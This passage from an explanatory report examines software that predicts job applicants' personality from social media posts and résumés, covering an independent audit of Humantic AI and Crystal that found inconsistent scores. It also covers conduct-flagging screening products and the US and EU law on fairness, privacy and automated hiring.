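| −.10 | −.03 |
| 0 | .06 |
| .10 | .15 |
| .20 | .25 |

A little extra information could therefore matter more than the trait itself. That information could plausibly be about intelligence, because Kulkarni and colleagues found that the language of Facebook posts predicted IQ scores better than Big Five questionnaires did. In Van Iddekinge's study, recruiters' ratings of students' intelligence and writing correlated at .23 with the students' entrance test scores. But the ratings did not correlate with overall job performance, so the extra information does not always help.

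The extra term can also be negative. In the same study, recruiters' ratings of conscientiousness correlated at .08 with questionnaire scores, and those scores correlated at −.02 with performance. Multiplying the two gives a predicted correlation of almost exactly zero between the ratings and performance, but the observed correlation was −.18. The ratings were related to performance in a way that had little to do with the trait, either by chance or because recruiters were rewarding the wrong things.

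### Applicants who change their posts

Job seekers have good reason to edit their profiles, since recruiters mark people down for swearing and drinking. Zhang and colleagues advise them to consider cleaning up their pages and limiting what strangers can see. Information Age's *What your social media posts reveal* mentions new services that screen and scrub applicants' profiles.

Mönke and Schäpers suggest that applicants who feel watched may present themselves less truthfully, which would make their profiles less informative. The size of this effect is unclear. Researchers could measure it by telling a random half of a group of job seekers that software will score their posts, then comparing what the two halves post and how accurate their scores are.

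Applicants can fake the tone of their posts more easily than their work history. Former colleagues can see a LinkedIn profile and may object to an invented job, but nobody is likely to object if an applicant deletes complaints or has a chatbot write cheerful posts about teamwork. These edits can mislead software that relies on word choice. For example, an applicant can take a few minutes to remove "sick of", a sign of high neuroticism on Facebook, and add "blessed", a sign of low neuroticism.

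Editing posts could change who gets shortlisted without much effect on the overall correlation, so a vendor that reported only the correlation would miss most of the harm. Suppose a quarter of applicants edit their posts and raise their text-based conscientiousness scores by one standard deviation, and that editing is unrelated to how conscientious they are. The correlation between text-based and questionnaire scores would fall only from .30 to about .28. But if the employer shortlists the top 10%, those who edited would take about 64% of the places.

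Organised people who plan ahead may be the most likely to tidy their profiles before applying for a job, in which case a tidy profile would be a sign of conscientiousness. It would become a weaker sign as advice to tidy profiles spread and the work became easier, because careless applicants could then get the same result from a profile-cleaning service.

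## Audits of commercial personality prediction tools

Companies have sold personality scores to employers for years, but no published study appears to have tested whether scores computed from job seekers' posts predict their later job performance. Independent researchers have tested whether two of these products, Humantic AI and Crystal, give consistent results. They found that scores from a person's résumé barely agreed with scores from the same person's LinkedIn page.

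### What the vendors sold

Humantic AI offered recruiters a candidate's Big Five scores without a questionnaire. Its software accepted text, résumé files, LinkedIn addresses, Twitter usernames or just an email address. Crystal advertised that it could predict anyone's personality from a LinkedIn profile or résumé with an average accuracy of 80%.

Both products report scores on DiSC, a four-trait scheme popular in management training. The traits are Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls Calculativeness). Humantic AI scores each trait from 0 to 10 and also scores the Big Five traits, while Crystal divides 100 points among the four DiSC traits. According to the DiSC website, DiSC scores are not recommended for screening job applicants.

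Employers could also rank applicants by how closely they matched an ideal profile. Humantic AI let employers use an existing employee's LinkedIn page as the ideal.

### How the audit worked

For *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40, of whom 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter usernames. The average age was 26 and 60% were Asian, so the sample does not represent job applicants in general. The researchers bought ordinary memberships for about $3,000 and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021. Like other customers, they could see the scores but not the software that produced them.

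They compared scores for the same person while changing one feature at a time, as far as they could:

- the file format of the résumé (PDF or Word for Humantic AI, PDF or plain text for Crystal)
- whether the résumé contained a LinkedIn address
- the source of the text (résumé, LinkedIn or Twitter)
- the date on which the software scored an identical résumé
- the date of the LinkedIn page or Twitter account, which people could update between tests

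To measure stability, they ranked the participants on each trait under both conditions and correlated the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank. They also tested whether scores rose or fell overall.

### Results for each tool

The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits.

| Comparison | Crystal, DiSC | Humantic AI, DiSC | Humantic AI, Big Five |
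|---|---|---|---|
| Same résumé, scored twice in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same résumé, 31 days apart | 1.00 | .97 to 1.00 | .96 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé, two file formats | .82 to .92 | .99 to 1.00 | .98 to .99 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn address | Not tested | .36 to .69 | .08 to .42 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn page | .23 to .53 | .09 to .39 | .12 to .22 |
| LinkedIn page, 7 to 10 months apart | .53 to .87 | .22 to .66 | .69 to .77 |
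| Résumé and Twitter account | Not available | −.52 to .10 | −.23 to .23 |
| LinkedIn page and Twitter account | Not available | −.43 to .02 | −.22 to .00 |
| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months apart | Not available | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Crystal gave identical scores when given the same file again, but its scores often changed when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. Scores from the two formats correlated at .82 for Dominance, .83 for Influence, .91 for Conscientiousness and .92 for Steadiness. Crystal's Steadiness and Conscientiousness scores fell into separate clusters, so a small difference in how the software read a file could move someone from one cluster to another. Crystal scored the PDFs up to four months before the plain text. Rhea and colleagues attribute the differences to the format because scores did not change during a later month of testing, but a software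 update before that month could also explain them.

The disagreement between résumé and LinkedIn scores is harder to dismiss. Crystal scored both sources on the same day, yet the correlations between them were only .23 to .53. Humantic AI scored the résumés in the table about four months after the LinkedIn pages, so changes to its software could have contributed to the disagreement. But the researchers also had scores for the original résumés from the same period as the LinkedIn scores. Among the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations between these two sets of scores ranged from −.31 to .30.

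Humantic AI also gave higher extraversion scores to LinkedIn pages than to résumés, with medians of 6.4 and 4.1 out of 10. If an employer scored some applicants from résumés and others from LinkedIn, the LinkedIn group would look more outgoing even if the two groups were equally outgoing.

### Records that did not belong together

Rhea and colleagues noticed that Humantic AI often gave identical scores to a LinkedIn page and a résumé containing that page's address. To find out why, they submitted documents containing a LinkedIn address and an email address, using their own accounts, and then a PDF that was blank except for the email address. Humantic AI returned the same personality scores for the PDF because it had stored the connection between the email address and the LinkedIn page.

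A linked résumé could also affect the scores for the LinkedIn page, which changed when the researchers submitted one containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

Humantic AI sometimes linked an email address or social media account to the wrong person. One participant's résumé listed contact details for referees, and the software connected a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn page. If that referee later applied for a job, an employer could receive the participant's personality profile instead. In another test, the software linked a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer with the same name. Humantic AI reported 100% confidence in profiles based on a document with both an email address and a LinkedIn address, so a recruiter would have had no warning of a mistake.

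### Twitter accounts

The Twitter results are the most relevant to social media posts, but they come from few people. Humantic AI scored only 21 of the 32 accounts and rejected the other 11 as "thin". For the 20 people with both a résumé score and a Twitter score, the highest correlation between the two on any trait was .23. With so few people, the true correlation could be as high as about .6, which would still be far too low to treat the two sources as interchangeable.

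The same group also scored differently on Twitter than on LinkedIn. Among the 18 people with scores from both, median agreeableness was 6.3 on LinkedIn and 3.3 on Twitter, while median emotional stability was 4.9 on LinkedIn and 8.0 on Twitter. People may well write less politely on Twitter, but an employer who compared one applicant's LinkedIn score with another's Twitter score would mistake a difference between websites for a difference between applicants.

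Repeated Twitter scores matched perfectly after seven to nine months. This could mean that the software was extremely reliable, or that it stored its first scores and returned them later. To tell which, researchers would need to check how much each person had tweeted in between and whether the software had read the new tweets.

### The standard for decisions about individuals

Rhea and colleagues judged the tools by Nunnally and Bernstein's textbook standard for decisions about individuals, a reliability of at least .90 and preferably .95. The reason for setting it so high is the size of the error in one person's score:

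typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of .80, the typical error is 0.45 standard deviations, which can easily reverse the order of two applicants. The error falls to 0.32 at .90 and 0.22 at .95.

By this standard, Crystal failed on two of its four traits when the file format changed, and both tools failed on every trait when the source changed from a résumé to LinkedIn. Crystal's Dominance scores from the two sources correlated at .23, which means that about 58% of people would fall in the same half of the group both times, compared with 50% by chance.

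The stability standard is so demanding that even a good questionnaire only just meets it. Park's Facebook model would fail, with correlations of .62 to .74 between six-month periods. Humantic AI's Big Five scores from LinkedIn were about as stable, at .69 to .77, although people usually leave much of a LinkedIn page unchanged. But Marengo and Montag advise against using such predictions to assess individuals, which is what the vendors sold them for.

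### Why a stable score can still be wrong

An unstable score cannot be very accurate. Suppose that scores from a résumé and from a LinkedIn page measure a trait equally well and have unrelated errors. Each score's correlation with the trait is then the square root of the correlation between the two scores. For Humantic AI's extraversion scores, the correlation between the two sources is .12, so each score would correlate with extraversion at about .35. One source could be more accurate than the other, but an employer could not tell which from the audit.

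A stable score may still have nothing to do with personality, as the surname-length example showed. Crystal gave identical scores when the same résumé was resubmitted, which shows only that its software processed the same file in the same way.

Rhea and colleagues did not collect questionnaire scores or job performance records, so they could not test the tools' accuracy or their usefulness in hiring. Their conclusion that the tools "cannot be considered valid" is justified for products that let employers compare scores from different sources. Scores from LinkedIn pages alone might still contain some information about traits.

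### The vendors' replies and current claims

A week after testing began, Humantic AI discovered the audit and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the researchers declined, giving up possible access to the company's data and models. They had no reason to think Humantic AI changed its software in response, but could not rule it out. Neither company appears to have published a reply to the findings.

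Humantic AI now presents itself mainly as "Buyer Intelligence" for technology sales, although it also mentions use by hiring teams on another page. In its comparison with Crystal, the company lists "0.71 · Dr. Janz" as scientific validation but doesn't explain what was measured. If the figure is a correlation with questionnaire scores, it is about twice what published models achieve on social media posts and close to the agreement between two questionnaires. Such a result would need support from a published study that describes the sample and the test.

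Crystal's *Personality API methodology* claims an accuracy of about 85% for predictions and 95% for profiles of people who have taken its questionnaire. It bases the 85% on reports by the people profiled and their peers, but does not define a correct prediction. Crystal's homepage also reports that acquaintances judged people's results accurate in 93.3% of 22,902 ratings. These ratings are weak evidence, because people readily accept general, flattering descriptions as accurate. Crystal could test for this by showing some raters a randomly chosen stranger's results under their friend's name.

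The methodology page also shows how much the predictions rely on a person's career. Crystal lists "therapist" and "nurse" among the strongest signals of Steadiness and "president" among those of Dominance. A hospital that used the Steadiness score to assess nurses would partly be getting back their job title, which it already has. Job titles are also poor evidence of personality. In the Estonian questionnaire data, occupation accounted for no more than 7% of the variance in any Big Five trait.

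ZoomInfo, another sales software company, says in its *Crystal Knows Review 2026* that Crystal still has a product for hiring. There appears to be no newer published independent audit of either tool, so the 2022 results may not apply to their current software.

### IBM's withdrawal of Personality Insights

IBM Watson Personality Insights, which produced the scores in Kern and colleagues' study of Twitter users, is no longer available. IBM stopped accepting new users on 1 December 2020 and scheduled all remaining copies of the service for deletion on 1 December 2021. It offered no direct replacement, but pointed customers to a product that extracts keywords, sentiment and emotion from text.

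The only public explanation for the withdrawal of Watson PI seems to be a brief reply on IBM's community forum. Jones (2020) asked about the decision in *Watson PI Deprecated*, and Sean Sodha, writing as "we", replied that the service was ending because it had been "frozen" for several years. He mentioned neither accuracy nor ethical concerns, so the withdrawal is not evidence that IBM had lost confidence in the method.

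Humantic AI advertised itself as an alternative to IBM Watson that also accepted Twitter usernames. In April 2021, a former IBM customer recommended it in the same forum thread, while Rhea and colleagues were in the middle of their audit.

### Products that flag conduct

Many companies that screen applicants' online presence now look for particular kinds of behavior rather than estimate personality traits. Fama was already doing this for about 100 large companies in 2018, according to Axios' *"Extreme vetting" for hiring* (2018). It now says it has delivered more than 45 million reports to over 3,600 customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026), which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal. Its competitor Ferretly searches text, photographs and memes for signs of harassment, violence, prejudice or drug use. Employers once reserved such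 detailed checks mostly for executives, but cheaper software has extended them to more junior staff. Some employers also pay to keep monitoring people after hiring them.

An employer can check a conduct report more easily than a personality score. If the software flags a threat, a person can read the post and judge whether it was a joke or a quotation. A conscientiousness score of 4 out of 10 can't be checked this way because it doesn't come from a single post. But even a correctly flagged post does not show that the applicant will behave badly at work, and the employer still needs to confirm that the applicant wrote it.

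Ferretly generally alerts an employer when it is at least 70% confident that an account belongs to the applicant. If its confidence figures are accurate, about 30% of matches at that threshold belong to someone else. Deleting an account may not protect an applicant, since some verification companies are developing tools that flag people with unusually little online history.

Other products, such as Eightfold AI's, score how well an applicant matches a job. The company faces a lawsuit over its alleged use of scraped personal data, according to The Daily Dot's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Scored Job Applicants Using Billions of Data Points* (2026).

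### A related test of CV scoring

In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested match scores on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Manatal also collects applicants' public social media data, but this test concerned CVs, so it provides no evidence about personality predictions.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two platforms that score CVs. The first test used ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten applicants with identical CVs, with one applicant sent to each advertisement. The second sent all ten applicants to a single advertisement, and both tests were repeated for a legal officer. Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

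In the equivalent test in 2021, Crystal gave each résumé the same scores both times. Talenteria says it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, which may explain some of the variation in its results, since language models can produce different outputs for the same request. An employer could measure this variation before buying such a product by submitting the same résumé ten times.

Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description than to human-written CVs, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of the applicants' employers and universities.

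## Fairness, privacy and the law when employers use these predictions

Most ethical objections to predicting personality from posts are stronger against hiring than against career advice. A job applicant can lose an interview because a score changes with the source of the text, but the same flaw matters little to someone who only wanted ideas for a new career. Laws in the United States and the European Union also focus on hiring. They mostly require notice or forbid discrimination, and few require an employer to show that a score predicts job performance.

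### Career advice and selection

Suppose a woman pastes her own posts into a careers website, which suggests accountancy. She chose the posts, and she can see the result and ignore it. She can also take a questionnaire or talk to an accountant. But if she trusts a bad suggestion too much, she could spend a year training for the wrong occupation, and a 17-year-old who uses the website may never look at the occupations it left out.

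When an employer scores an applicant's social media posts, the employer decides how to use the score, and the applicant may not know it exists. If the employer asks for permission, she may agree only because she fears she won't be hired if she refuses. The employer is also unlikely to discover that it wrongly rejected someone, because it never sees how that person would have worked.

Errors do more damage when many employers use the same product. Suppose ten employers each shortlist a third of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. If all ten use the same score with the same cutoff, the chance is about 67%.

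Career advice can turn into selection if, for example, a careers website sells its users' scores to recruiters or a job centre cuts the benefits of people who ignore its recommendations. It remains advice only if users control who sees their results and lose nothing by ignoring them.

### Protected traits in posts

Posts can reveal an applicant's religion, pregnancy or illness, which American employers are generally not allowed to hold against them. Even if explicit mentions are deleted, software can still pick up indirect signs, such as a long break from work. Even a perfectly accurate trait score can reveal something about health. Neuroticism is related to depression, so an employer who rejects people with high neuroticism scores will probably reject a disproportionate number of people with depression.

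The best reply is that a recruiter who opens a profile sees all this information and the photographs too, while software can pass on only five trait scores. To support that reply, a vendor would have to show that the scores don't reveal the protected facts. It could recruit volunteers who disclose their religion and health, then test whether a second program can guess these from the scores alone. The vendor would also need evidence that recruiters who receive the scores stop looking at the profiles.

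### Disadvantaged groups and people who do not post

American employers often check for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978:

impact ratio = pass rate of one group / pass rate of the group that passes most often

It is a warning sign when one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. If an employer screened applicants using the agreeableness ratings that Peters and Matz obtained from GPT models, and half the women passed, men's pass rate would be about 36% of women's. With questionnaire scores, it would be 88%.

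Since 1991, federal law has forbidden American employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs according to race, sex, religion or national origin. An employer therefore cannot correct a biased score by comparing men only with other men, and has to repair the model or stop using it.

People who rarely post may get no score. An employer who rejects applicants without a score will exclude older people more often, since few older people use sites such as X. Giving unscored applicants the average score does little to help, because an employer who shortlists only high scorers will still reject them. They need another way to apply that is given equal weight.

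Interviews and informal cybervetting are biased too. Recruiters in Van Iddekinge's study preferred the Facebook profiles of White students without predicting performance any better. Software is easier to test for bias, since a researcher can submit thousands of profiles that differ only in a name or a dialect. These points support testing the software, but they don't show that a given product would pass. An employer would need to assess the same applicants by software and by human review, then compare pass rates and later performance. A quick look at Facebook is a low standard, so the comparison should also include structured interviews.

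### Posts written for other readers

People write posts for friends, fans or strangers who share a hobby. Friends would recognise a joke about hating Mondays, but an employer looking for signs of laziness may take it seriously. An argument for using the posts is that they are public, and people may be more candid in them than in an interview. A survey could establish whether the writers expected employers to score their posts, rather than just be able to read them.

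Treating applicants fairly requires telling them about the scoring, which undermines the argument from candour. Posts are candid because their writers aren't thinking about employers, and applicants who know about the scoring can edit what they have written. A vendor would therefore need evidence that its scores remain accurate for people who knew about the scoring in advance, and results from unsuspecting volunteers can't provide it.

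### Scores that applicants cannot see or contest

If the software reads someone else's account, an applicant who never sees her score can't point out the mistake. Human recruiters seldom explain their rejections either, and software at least leaves a record that a company could disclose. This would be a convincing defense of the software if vendors published how many applicants asked for their scores, how many disputed them, and how often a dispute changed the decision.

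Some errors would remain hard to contest even with full disclosure. It is harder for an applicant to prove that she is conscientious than to prove that a tweet is not hers. She could offer a questionnaire result, but an employer may suspect her of slanting the answers.

### Hiring people who resemble current employees

If employers hire people whose scores match the typical profile of an occupation, the occupation may become more uniform. With scores as inaccurate as those from posts, the uniformity would be mostly in how people write. Suppose the scores correlate at .30 with the trait, and an employer hires the third of applicants whose scores are closest to the average for the job. If both the score and the trait follow bell curves and the applicants are centred on that average, the variance of the scores among those hired falls to 6% of its original level. The remaining variance of the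 trait is

1 − .30² × (1 − .06) = .915

The standard deviation of the scores falls by about 75%, while that of the trait falls by only 4%. The new employees would use similar vocabulary, and perhaps share a similar background, but their personalities would vary almost as much as before.

An employer might defend favoring applicants who resemble people already in the occupation by citing Rossetti and colleagues, who found that people who differ from others in their occupation are more likely to leave it. That finding is based on questionnaire scores, so the employer would need to show that text-based scores also predict who leaves. Software might also find good applicants with unusual careers whom a recruiter would overlook. To test this, the employer could compare the backgrounds, performance and turnover of people hired with and without the scores over several years.

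### US consumer-report law and Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and supply reports on them. It covers reports about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" if an employer uses them in hiring, and a personality score easily fits that description.

Before ordering such a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy. The reporting company must take reasonable steps to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate anything she disputes.

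Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026, alleging that it ignored its duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) alleges that the company rates applicants' likelihood of success from 0 to 5, using data that include social media profiles and inferences about personality. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs say the platform labels applicants "team player" or "introvert". They have to prove only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required steps, not that the scores are biased or wrong.

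Eightfold denies the allegations. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the company told the media that it does "not scrape social media and the like" and that its platform uses data from candidates and customers. The plaintiffs say the company's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources. Both accounts could be partly true if Eightfold uses professional sites but not personal ones.

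The company also argues that the Act does not apply to it. In April 2026 it said the Act does not cover software that analyses applicants' own information for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

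A federal judge heard arguments on 4 August, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), and no ruling on the motion appears to have been published. Federal guidance from 2024 had supported the plaintiffs' reading of the Act, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025, leaving the court to interpret the Act without that guidance.

A win for the plaintiffs would strengthen the case for applying the Act to vendors that score posts. The Act would probably still not cover a recruiter who reads or scores the posts herself, since no outside company supplies a report. The accuracy duty may not help much either. Attributing a stranger's tweets to an applicant is a factual error, but wrongly rating her as careless based on her own tweets is a poor inference, and it is unclear whether the Act requires proof that such inferences are sound.

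Companies are also exempt from disclosing "risk scores or predictors" to people who ask to see their file, so an applicant would have to rely on the copy of the report that the employer must give her before rejecting her.

In their complaint, Sagafi and colleagues also quote marketing material that describes training the Eightfold score on which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. A model trained on those outcomes learns to predict which candidates employers choose, and those may not be the ones who do the job best.

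### US discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

Federal laws prohibit employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age, disability and other characteristics. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, applicants must show that a selection method disadvantages a protected group, but not that the employer intended to discriminate. In a race or sex case, the employer then has to show that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In an age case, it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

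Disparate impact rules apply to any selection method, including scores from social media posts. They can require an employer to show that a score predicts job performance, but only after applicants show that it produces unequal results between groups. A score that does not predict performance would not violate these rules if it rejected every group at the same rate.

The leading case on hiring software is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected for all of them. One tool compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). The case may determine whether applicants can sue a company that makes software for predicting personality from social media posts, although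 it doesn't concern that kind of software.

In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its tools allegedly take part in hiring decisions by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The court contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim.

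A ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's discrimination law can apply to jobs in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. The court also let one applicant pursue a claim that the software infers poor health from signs such as medical leave. A vendor whose software inferred illness from social media posts might face a similar claim.

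The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this, saying its tools assess qualifications and its customers control the decisions, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

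In May 2026 a judge held that Workday could withhold its bias tests of the skills-matching tool. Strydom explains that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A vendor can therefore test its software thoroughly without applicants or even its customers learning the results.

Disability law may also limit the use of these predictions, because it bars employers from requiring medical examinations before a job offer. In Karraker v. Rent-A-Center (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test partly designed to detect mental illness was a medical examination. No court appears to have decided whether a neuroticism score computed from posts counts as one.

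### The federal position on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department argued that the federal employment commission's disparate impact guidelines conflict with the main civil rights statute (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The attorneys general of 14 states replied on 17 September that disparate impact claims remain valid under state and federal law.

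None of these statements changes the statute. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into it in 1991, and applicants can still sue, as Mobley has done. But federal investigators are less likely to collect the evidence for them, which is a serious disadvantage for applicants who don't know how an employer scored them.

### State and New York City rules

Several states and New York City have rules on automated hiring, all broad enough to cover a trait score computed from posts, at least when the score plays a large enough part in the decision. California's civil rights regulations are unusually explicit, since their examples of automated systems include those that analyse applicant data acquired from third parties.

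| Rule | Start date | Main requirement for hiring | Proof that the prediction works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Annual independent bias audit, published results, notice to candidates | No |
| California civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; bias testing can count as evidence | Only to defend unequal results |
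| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | 1 January 2026 | Notice; no discriminatory use of AI | No general duty |
| Texas AI governance act | 1 January 2026 | No intentional discrimination | No |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice, risk assessment and a right to opt out, with exceptions | In one exception |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice and disclosure | No |
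| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 October 2027 (hiring notices) | Notice of the tool, the personal data it uses and how it assesses them | No |

California's privacy regulations come closest to directly requiring that these predictions be valid. They apply when software fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can refuse an applicant's request to opt out if it uses the software only to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception for a personality score would need evidence that the score indicates ability to do the job.

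New York City's audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity but does not test whether the predictions are accurate, so a program that gave applicants random numbers would normally pass. Enforcement was also weak for years, and in December 2025 the state comptroller called it "ineffective". Mills reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines.

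Federal officials have tried to limit state regulation of AI, but the most comprehensive bill drafted in Congress by mid-2026 would let states keep regulating its use in employment, according to Epstein Becker Green.

### EU data protection rules on profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers traits inferred from posts. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Public posts are still personal data, so an employer needs a legal basis for using them and must tell the applicant.

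Consent is a poor legal basis for processing applicants' data, because it must be free and an applicant may fear the consequences of refusing. Consent is more plausible when someone submits her own posts for career advice, although those posts may contain information about friends who have not consented. Employers can instead claim a legitimate interest, but the processing must be necessary for that interest. In a 2017 opinion, EU data protection authorities advised employers not to assume that they may use a profile just because it is public, and said that the information should be relevant to the job.

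EU law has stricter rules for data about health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly. The rules make an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. The exception may apply to the religion of someone who posts about her church, but it does not apply to depression that is merely inferred from someone's word choice.

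Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Having a person approve the decision may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's personality score that largely determines whom a recruiter interviews. If the GDPR allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, the applicant can demand human review and contest the result.

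The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate but sets no minimum correlation between scores and job performance. The best argument for requiring evidence is an indirect one, that an employer can hardly claim processing someone's posts is necessary for choosing good workers if nobody has shown that the scores help to identify them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software for analysing job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt if they perform only a minor task, but not if they profile people, so a program that infers an applicant's traits from social media posts for an employer cannot use this exemption. A tool that gives career advice only to the person who submitted the posts is probably outside the recruitment category, unless its maker also intends employers to use it.

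The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments moved the start of the duties for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Vendors will then have to manage risks, use suitable and sufficiently representative data, allow for human oversight, and state how accurate their systems are. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

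The AI Act goes further than most American rules by requiring vendors to test their systems for the intended purpose. But it does not require hiring scores to predict job performance. A vendor that describes its purpose as "estimating personality" might report only that its scores agree with questionnaires, and leave the employer to assume that they also predict job performance. Vendors of recruitment systems also carry out the required conformity assessment without an outside body.

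One part of the Act, a ban on certain kinds of social scoring, has applied since February 2025. It covers scores that are based on predicted personality characteristics and lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated social context. An applicant rejected over posts she wrote for friends could argue that the ban covers her case. The employer would answer that assessing her for a job is a legitimate purpose. No court appears to have ruled on the question.
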